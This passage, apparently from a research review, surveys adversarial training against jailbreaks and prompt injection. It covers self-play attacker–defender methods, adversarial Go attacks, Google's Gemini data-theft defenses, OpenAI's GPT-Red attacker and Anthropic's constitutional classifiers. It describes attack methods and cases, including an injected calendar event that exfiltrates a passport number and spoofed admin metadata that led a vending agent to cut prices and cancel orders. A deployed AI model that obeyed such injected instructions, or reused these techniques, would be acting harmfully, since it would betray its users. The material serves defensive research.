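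| Harmless | Refusal | h − f | f − h |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f | −h − f |

These rewards favour refusing a harmful request over giving a safe partial answer, whereas OpenAI's safe completions encourage the opposite. Liu and colleagues also add smaller rewards for correct formatting and, for the attacker, for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

One experiment started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed and compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. Both models also received some ordinary fine-tuning. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, the attack success rate was 24.0% after self-play and 43.2% after training on fixed attacks. However, the self-play model answered only 80.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 89.4% for the other model, so some of the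 improvement may come from refusing more prompts in general.

The WildJailbreak prompts are static. Liu and colleagues also tested the models against an attacking system that planned multi-turn conversations, with ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests. Self-play lowered the share of requests on which the attack succeeded from 76% to 42% for the standard Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B.

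### What the equilibrium result guarantees

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simpler game. A reward model gives −1 for an unsafe response and a score between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The players solve

$$\min_{A}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big],\qquad x\sim A,\quad y\sim D(x)$$

where A is the attacker's strategy for choosing a prompt x, D is the defender's strategy for choosing a response y, and r is the reward model's score. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The theorem states that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt.

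The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a reward of −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward must be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

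The argument assumes that a refusal never counts as unsafe. It also defines safety as whatever the reward model scores as safe, so a defender could reach equilibrium and still give dangerous answers that the reward model misses. Most importantly, it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody has shown for a language model.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Real models sample their responses, so for them the argument restricts only the average reward. Suppose a defender answers some rare prompt dangerously one time in ten and earns the full reward of 1 the other nine times. Its average reward on that prompt is 0.8, which can be consistent with equilibrium.

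*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Every response the defender might sample must then score at least as well as a refusal. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires the stronger assumption that the defender responds optimally to every prompt. Such a defender is safe by this definition against any attacker, but is difficult to train.

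### Two models that take turns

MAGIC argues that when an attacker and defender share weights in self-play, their objectives push those weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues saw a possible symptom of this when their model sometimes refused to write attacks. MAGIC uses separate models and trains them alternately with GRPO, freezing one while the other learns. The defender trains on a group of its responses to each attack, and the attacker on a group of its attacks for each request. Before the first round, the attacker learns from examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request.

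The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own library of strategies, and X-Teaming is the multi-turn attack Liu and colleagues used.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (static) | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
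| X-Teaming | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

MAGIC did best in every row, but its lead was much larger on the static test than against adaptive attackers. X-Teaming still succeeded on most requests.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. When they froze it after its initial training and trained only the defender, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But this defender answered only 81.2% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this experiment, continuing to train the attacker made the defender more useful but no safer against static attacks.

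The attacker's initial strength seems to matter more than how often training switches between attacker and defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues normally switched every ten steps. Switching every step barely changed the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak, which was 22.9% compared with 21.8%. Starting with an untrained attacker raised the rate to 32.1%, although results varied widely between the three runs. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so a defender that faces a weak attacker wins from the start and learns little.

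### Rewards that are not exact opposites

In a zero-sum game, the attacker is rewarded for anything that lowers the defender's reward. Self-RedTeam's attacker, for example, gets a higher reward when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers. This may help correct over-refusal, but it also rewards the attacker for something other than a security failure.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes AdvGame, which trains two models with rewards that need not sum to zero. AdvGame updates the models by comparing pairs of outputs, because GRPO was unstable in the paper's experiments. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison of published results for Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's defender, 41.1% against Self-RedTeam's, and between 21.2% and 31.7% against their own defenders. The methods differ in many ways,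 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. In the AdvGame paper's own evaluation, its defender also resisted PAIR and TAP better than the alternatives did, though these attacks generally succeeded more often than static ones.

The case for separate rewards is clearer for agents. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, train an agent to resist indirect prompt injections while an attacker revises its injections during the task. The defender's reward is

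$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it resists but does not finish}\\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeds}\end{cases}$$

The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed attack in the correct format. In the email example, the attacker gains nothing by preventing the summary unless it also gets the lunch into the calendar. The defender gets credit for finishing the summary only if it doesn't also book the lunch.

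### Keeping past opponents

CoER also keeps up to four earlier versions of each model as opponents, to prevent cycling and forgetting. Of the training tasks that include an attack, 40% pair the two current models, 25% pair the current defender with an old attacker, and 25% pair the current attacker with an old defender. The other 10% use fixed attacks.

After this joint training, Zhang and colleagues used the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They collected 5,760 examples, mostly of these models resisting an attack and finishing the task, and fine-tuned the defender on them. The table shows results for 1,187 scenarios, averaged over three evaluations.

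| Training | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Joint training against current opponents and fixed attacks | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training that also includes past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by fine-tuning on the stronger models' examples | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Past opponents helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from imitating stronger models. Joint training still contributed to the success of that imitation. In a separate experiment with the same amount of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the untrained model on responses to fixed attacks, and attacks then succeeded in 15.0% of scenarios. Starting from the jointly trained defender alone reduced this to 9.0%, using the saved attackers to collect the examples alone reduced it to 6.0%, and doing both reduced it to 0.25%.

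However, the attackers in these tests came from joint training. Zhang and colleagues continued training one of them against the finished defender, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. This differs from training a new attacker, because the continued attacker retained behavior it had already learned, and the defender had trained against related attackers.

The final fine-tuning almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker, but it helped much less against a different one. On AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could revise each one once. Its attacks succeeded in 37.4% of scenarios before training, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the final fine-tuning. AgentLAB also uses different attack goals, which may explain part of the difference. The share of tasks the defender completed safely did rise, from 70.4% to 77.1%.

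### Three rounds of CHASE

CHASE gives its attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so the attacker has to discover strategies through RL. The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for how well that answer fulfils the original harmful request. It therefore gets little reward for turning a dangerous request into a harmless one.

Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained the defender, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with GRPO. The model usually refused in all its responses to a prompt or complied in all of them, so GRPO often had no difference to learn from. After GRPO training, the defender refused 48% of the attacks that had worked on the original model. The researchers then sampled many responses to each attack, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these refusals and ordinary helpful answers.

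They ran three rounds and carried both models from each round to the next. After each round, they tested the defender on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on, including PAIR and TAP. The harm score is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises to 1 as the answer becomes more specific and convincing.

| Round | Harm score on the five held-out attacks | CHASE attacker's success rate per request | Harm score of what the CHASE attacker obtained |
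|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The attacker's success rate rose because CHASE counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. The last column averages over all requests, including refused ones, so dividing it by the success rate gives the average harm of the answers the attacker got. This average fell from about 0.92 in the first round to 0.29 in the third. The attacker got more answers, but they were vague or unconvincing.

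Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking improvements from round to round as a sign that the game is converging. Results on held-out attacks support this to some extent, because the defender's training clearly helped against attacks other than CHASE's own. Even for PAIR, which adapts to the defender, the harm score on one set of requests fell from 0.629 before training to 0.218 after three rounds.

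But an attacker that could find only weak variations on its old strategies would produce much the same pattern. Each round would give the defender less to learn from, so the improvements would shrink even if serious weaknesses remained. Training a new attacker against the third defender could help separate these explanations, but CHASE's attacker always continued from its previous version. Some of the lower harm scores may also reflect broader refusals. After the first round, the defender answered all 100 ordinary requests, but only 44% of 250 harmless questions designed to look dangerous and only 8% of those set in games or fiction.

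### Nine rounds of Go

The board game Go allows a cleaner test because the winner is never in dispute, so neither a weak grader nor over-refusal can distort the result. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but in 2022 researchers found an attack that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late, although an amateur can easily learn to see it.

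In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo against this attack for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new defender until it won most games or used up its budget. The attacker could query the defender's network but could not see its weights.

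Visits per move measure how far KataGo looks ahead, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. At 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. But the ninth attacker, trained against the ninth defender, still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the final defender. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to exploit rings, and it had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. After training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, it won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits. The defender was harder to beat when it searched further ahead, so the nine rounds had given it some protection.

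Each defender trained on games from every previous round and so could still beat all the earlier attackers. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain the failure. The new attacker also exploited a ring, but one with a different shape. Changes in the size of the ring, its position or the stones inside it make little difference to a human player, but were enough to defeat a network that had trained on thousands of similar games.

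In the same experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained against, which made those defenders look robust. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of those defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had stopped improving.

Two other defences also failed. KataGo's developers added positions from known attacks to its training, but a new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Replacing the network with a different design, a vision transformer, also left the system vulnerable to ring attacks.

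### What carries over to language models

The Go result is worrying because Go should be an easy case. An attacker in Go can choose only among legal moves, but almost any text can be an attack on a language model. A Go program also can't become overcautious and refuse harmless requests, as a chatbot can. Nine rounds of attack and retraining with perfect grading did not teach a superhuman Go program to recognise variations on one attack, so a few rounds with an imperfect judge may not be enough for a chatbot.

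Language models may do better than KataGo for two reasons. KataGo learned only from Go games, while a language model has learned from a vast range of text and may already have concepts that help it recognise a new variation of an attack. CHASE's improvement on held-out attacks is modest evidence for this. The Go attackers could also query the defender's network as often as they liked while planning a move, which an outsider attacking a commercial product usually cannot do.

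The Go study's method of testing defenders against new attackers applies more directly to language models than its win rates do. The Go defender would have looked nearly unbeatable if Tseng and colleagues had tested it only against the attackers it had trained on. CoER's defender looked nearly as good until GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks. OpenAI trains GPT-Red and its defenders against each other on a much larger scale, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

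## Adversarial training of production models

A company that retrains a commercial model has to make it more robust without making it noticeably worse at anything else, and has to repeat this for the next release. A research model can be useful in an experiment even if it refuses half of all harmless questions, but few people would pay for it. Google described its work on Gemini in 2025. OpenAI later described an attacker for its browser agent, and then GPT-Red.

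### Google's training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks that steal private data. For example, a user might mention her passport number to Gemini and then ask it to summarise her last email, which contains an instruction to send the number to a stranger. In another version, a shared calendar event contains an instruction to copy the number into the event's description.

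The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so the researchers looked for a single text that worked in many conversations. They refined each text on one set of invented conversations and tested it on others. The success rate is the share of new conversations in which the best text worked.

They used three search methods. In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to make the forbidden tool call. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the call more likely. They also adapted TAP, which needs only Gemini's output. TAP's usual judge model helped little because the number is either sent or not, so they scored each attempt by comparing Gemini's response, character by character, with the call the attacker wanted. In every setting, at least one method succeeded in more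 than 70% of conversations against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Finding an effective text cost less than $10.

Each search produced too few working attacks for training, so Shi and colleagues had a model adapt the successful ones to new situations and writing styles, which produced many thousands more. To get a good response to each attack, they placed a warning after the untrusted text, ran the attack again and kept the response if the attack failed. A classifier then removed responses that didn't fit the user's request. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the results and also trained it with RL, which doesn't need example responses.

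The table shows success rates in percent. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, mostly because beam search's random tokens almost stopped working. TAP still succeeded in about half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains this, since models that follow instructions better can also be easier to attack.

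Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only on these attacks.

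In the hardest case, a simple warning reduced the attack's success more than adversarial training did. With a notice after the calendar text telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning is designed only for this kind of theft, and it could interfere when a user wants the agent to send her passport number to an airline.

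The training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's general performance, so Google kept the data in its training mixture. But Shi and colleagues used the same search methods for training and testing, and they say they can't quantify how well the training protects against other methods.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

Each of the Gemini attacks was designed to trigger a single extra tool call. In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker used against its Atlas browser agent that could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, as in the demonstration where the agent resigned on the user's behalf.

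In such a long task, an attacker that sees only whether the final action happened gets very little information about what to change. OpenAI therefore let the attacker send each draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's complete reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise its draft several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI used RL to train the attacker on this whole process.

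When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the browser agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. The company also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. In response to one new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users.

Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, which is good evidence that the search was useful. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The company still advised users to stay logged out of websites when possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid giving the agent very broad instructions.

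Anthropic and Meta have disclosed less about how they train their production models against injections. Wallace and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 report on that model's safety, as an example of adversarial training with RL. Anthropic does publish results against adaptive attackers, broken down by use, such as coding. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no such breakdown, and Google's model card for Gemini 3 reported only improvements over earlier models. Meta researchers helped develop SecAlign and RL-Hammer, but the papers on these methods describe experiments, mostly on open-weight models, rather than how Meta trains its own products.

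### How GPT-Red searches for an attack

OpenAI's most detailed account covers GPT-Red, from July 2026. GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so it can't change the user's request or a file of standing instructions the user has written for the agent. Some tasks also require the attack to fit a tool's output format or stay under a length limit. The goals of its attacks include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

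GPT-Red has a command line and a tool for querying the defender. It saves a draft attack in a file and submits it. Software inserts the draft into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns the result, along with comments from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red edits the file and tries again until it accepts a draft or runs out of time.

It can also write programs that test many drafts at once. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, it tested five wordings of a message five times each and submitted one that had worked every time. In another, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over a series of queries.

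The researchers tested the value of this tool using an attacker without special training. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its drafts broke more scenarios than one that wrote each draft independently, and the difference grew with more queries.

### One iteration of self-play

Both sides start as models that already reason well. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. Software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
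2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, and gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one. Software discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules and the task is sound. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. Software inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
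6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task. The two rewards usually aren't exact opposites.
7. RL updates both the attacker and the defender.

In the email example, when the assistant opens the inbox, software would pause it and let GPT-Red rewrite the stranger's message. GPT-Red might try several versions on the assistant before submitting one. The assistant would then read that version, and graders would check the calendar and the summary.

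Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether training the attacker makes the defender more robust. They trained a small GPT-5-series defender against each of three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a fixed model that could also query the defender, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out direct injections. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it.

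GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training matched the RL stage of recent GPT-5 models in scale, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published RL run devoted to safety. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay honest and good at following instructions.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

Training on this scale needs a huge number of realistic scenarios. OpenAI gets most of them by converting tasks it already uses to train its models. The task stays the same, except that the attacker can edit one piece of outside content before the defender reads it. As OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to its ordinary training, the attacker also gets new places to attack.

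The converted tasks involve web pages, services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, tools from outside developers, and coding projects. For some tasks, GPT-Red produces its attack as an image. In one, it created a realistic receipt from a coffee supplier containing a web address for stealing data. If the attack replaces an image that the user's task depends on, the new image must keep the facts needed for the task. Otherwise, the defender could fail the task without having been hijacked.

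For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues expanded IH-Challenge, whose tasks are graded by code. In the jailbreak scenarios, the attacker tries to steer a harmless conversation, such as one about debugging software, towards forbidden help, such as writing malware.

### Why GPT-Red trained against many defenders

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, including past models up to GPT-5.5. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker does better if it first tests how each one behaves.

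To see whether this worked, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer. This shows that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks, but an attacker could do that and still use the same attack every time against a given defender. The evidence for variety against a single defender is weaker, because the researchers judged it by reading examples. PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies would be one way to measure it.

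Training both sides together also seemed to help the attacker retain old strategies. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to repeat itself.

### GPT-Red against people and products

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, Wallace and colleagues recreated scenarios from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

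Much of this advantage seems to come from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and much better with the query tool. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The comparison couldn't measure this, because the scenarios were fixed in advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still find problems that GPT-Red misses.

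The researchers also tested GPT-Red against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, using ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-5.5 without that training made similar progress on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

GPT-Red then attacked a real product, Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested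 when it published the results. The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, but a single success on one product doesn't give a success rate.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted

Wallace and colleagues explain in their shorter account that they finished training GPT-Red and then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's RL training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's training opponents. OpenAI had been using earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the shorter account. Each release is therefore something like one round of the training loop, and OpenAI completed these rounds in about six months.

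GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the largest. The table gives OpenAI's main results.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
| Fake chain of thought | An attacker that specialised in this class | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Competition scenarios, repeated | GPT-Red, with queries to the model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
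| Held-out hard attacks and domains | Mainly GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Original attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded |

GPT-5.6 is far more robust than GPT-5.1 to fake chains of thought, which imitate the defender's own reasoning. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training on GPT-Red's attacks.

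The researchers built the held-out test sets in several ways. They ran a collection of GPT-Red's attacks repeatedly against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded least often, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding out of the injection training. A good score on coding therefore means resistance learned on emails and web pages carries over to a different kind of work.

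These sets are deliberately hard, which is why GPT-5.6 could fail on almost half of one of them even though fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded in the competition scenarios. Some of the failures may also be grading errors or ambiguous cases. But a low average can hide a small group of very effective attacks. The Next Web reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older GPT-5 model and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who already has one of the strongest attacks would still have a reasonable chance of success.

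OpenAI says the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities and that it tested for over-refusal, but it gives no figures for either. The attack tests left out the safeguards OpenAI's products add around the model, so real attackers should succeed less often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

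### Tests with other attackers

Most of this evidence comes from the attacker that also supplied the training data. Tests on held-out scenarios and strong attacks show that GPT-5.6 didn't just memorise its training examples, but the held-out attacks may still follow the same patterns as GPT-Red's training attacks. In the repeated competition exercise, GPT-Red could revise each attack against GPT-5.6 but had not been retrained against that model. In the Go experiment, a defender that beat every attacker it had trained against still lost most of its games to a new attacker.

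Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 provides a check with different attacks, using a benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6. They appear below next to the indirect-injection results that, according to TechRepublic, OpenAI added to its system card in August.

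| Model | OpenAI's test, success per attempt | Anthropic's test, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns measure different things, so the numbers aren't comparable. The order of the models should be, but it is reversed between the two tests. Luna was the most robust of the three against GPT-Red and the least robust in Anthropic's test. For Sol, a single attempt had roughly the same success rate in both tests (3.1% in Anthropic's). OpenAI found that each release was more robust than the last, but Anthropic's test showed almost no difference between Sol and GPT-5.5, with attack success rates of 20.0% and 20.8% within 15 attempts.

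GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so it isn't a baseline without adversarial training. Even so, GPT-5.6 was more robust than GPT-5.5 against GPT-Red's attacks, while other attacks showed no such gain. The simplest explanation is that part of what GPT-5.6 learned is specific to GPT-Red.

Claude Opus 5 did far better than Sol on the benchmark, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. However, Anthropic, a competitor, helped design the benchmark, which may favour its own models. If the difference holds up in independent tests, training on GPT-Red's attacks isn't the only way to make a model robust, and may not be the best one.

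Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Luna comes closer to the test that the Go result calls for, because they trained a new attacker directly against the model. The attacker succeeded 36% of the time on a benchmark that favours attackers. That rate is still much higher than OpenAI's own figures would suggest, and the attacker was trained with academic-scale resources rather than those of a leading AI company.

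### Jailbreaks, long conversations and images

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and images. OpenAI's later results are consistent with this for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on new versions of Sol and Luna released in August, describes tests of both with multi-turn jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. Both versions performed about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI calls the results provisional because it is still changing the test.

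Sol scored 100% on known injections in connected services such as email, according to the same report. One of Sol's predecessors had also scored 100%, so this test can no longer distinguish between models. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that in the original system card Sol scored only 91% on known injections in the outputs of developers' tools.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI relies more on other measures. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, each of which would work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor Sol and Terra as they generate answers and can stop an unsafe one. Wallace and colleagues plan to train future versions of GPT-Red more on jailbreaks, longer conversations and images, and to use those versions to train later GPT models.

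## Classifiers trained on AI-generated attacks

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train a separate filter on AI-generated attacks, like the classifiers that OpenAI added to Sol and Terra. Researchers at Anthropic turned to filters partly because of early experiments reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a model on attacks that had worked, but its resistance didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. A filter also has a simpler task than the main model, because it only has to decide whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. Training the filter can't make the main model worse at tasks such as mathematics, though a bad filter will block harmless requests.

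### Training the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their method has six steps:

1. Write a constitution. As in Constitutional AI, this is a list of rules in plain language, but here the rules describe kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals.
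2. Generate examples. A model trained to be helpful, without safety training, writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. A second model removes accidental refusals.
3. Vary the examples. Software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
4. Generate attacks. The helpful model receives descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
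5. Add ordinary harmless requests from outside contractors, to reduce false alarms.
6. Fine-tune one language model to classify the user's input and another to classify the response, then choose thresholds that keep false alarms below a set limit.

The attacking model in step 4 works from a prompt and doesn't learn from its failures, so the method is closer to training on attacks written in advance than to self-play. Scale seems to make up for some of this limitation, since the classifiers became more robust with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger underlying models.

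The output classifier has to work while the main model is still writing, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete response will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the response. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates for three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The response ends at the second token, and the low third estimate comes too late to matter. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train the classifier on its highest estimate so far, but this made training unstable, because only one token in each response then affects the weights. Their solution was to change gradually from one score to the other:

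$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega\,\max_{s\le t}\,\sigma(z_s)$$

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, σ turns it into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

This kind of filter can still act too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off responses where the classifier would have stopped them and found that about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts had already produced harmful information.

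### Three tests that measure different things

Anthropic tested the classifiers in three ways. The results are easy to confuse, partly because the first two tests used different systems.

| | Prototype bounty | Synthetic attacks | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | 10,000 prompts written in advance | 339 people, about 3,700 hours in a week |
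| What counts as success | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all ten questions | One prompt gets one harmful answer | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all eight questions |
| Result | No success | 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The second system had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model and refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' conversations. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, says it was not statistically significant. The increase was larger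 for questions about chemistry. The 4.4% is a success rate per attempt for static attacks, so it doesn't measure how often a person would succeed after revising one attack for a week.

The prototype bounty used adaptive attackers, who knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, none of which obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. Many of the best results exploited the grader, either by asking a more innocent question or by producing very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response.

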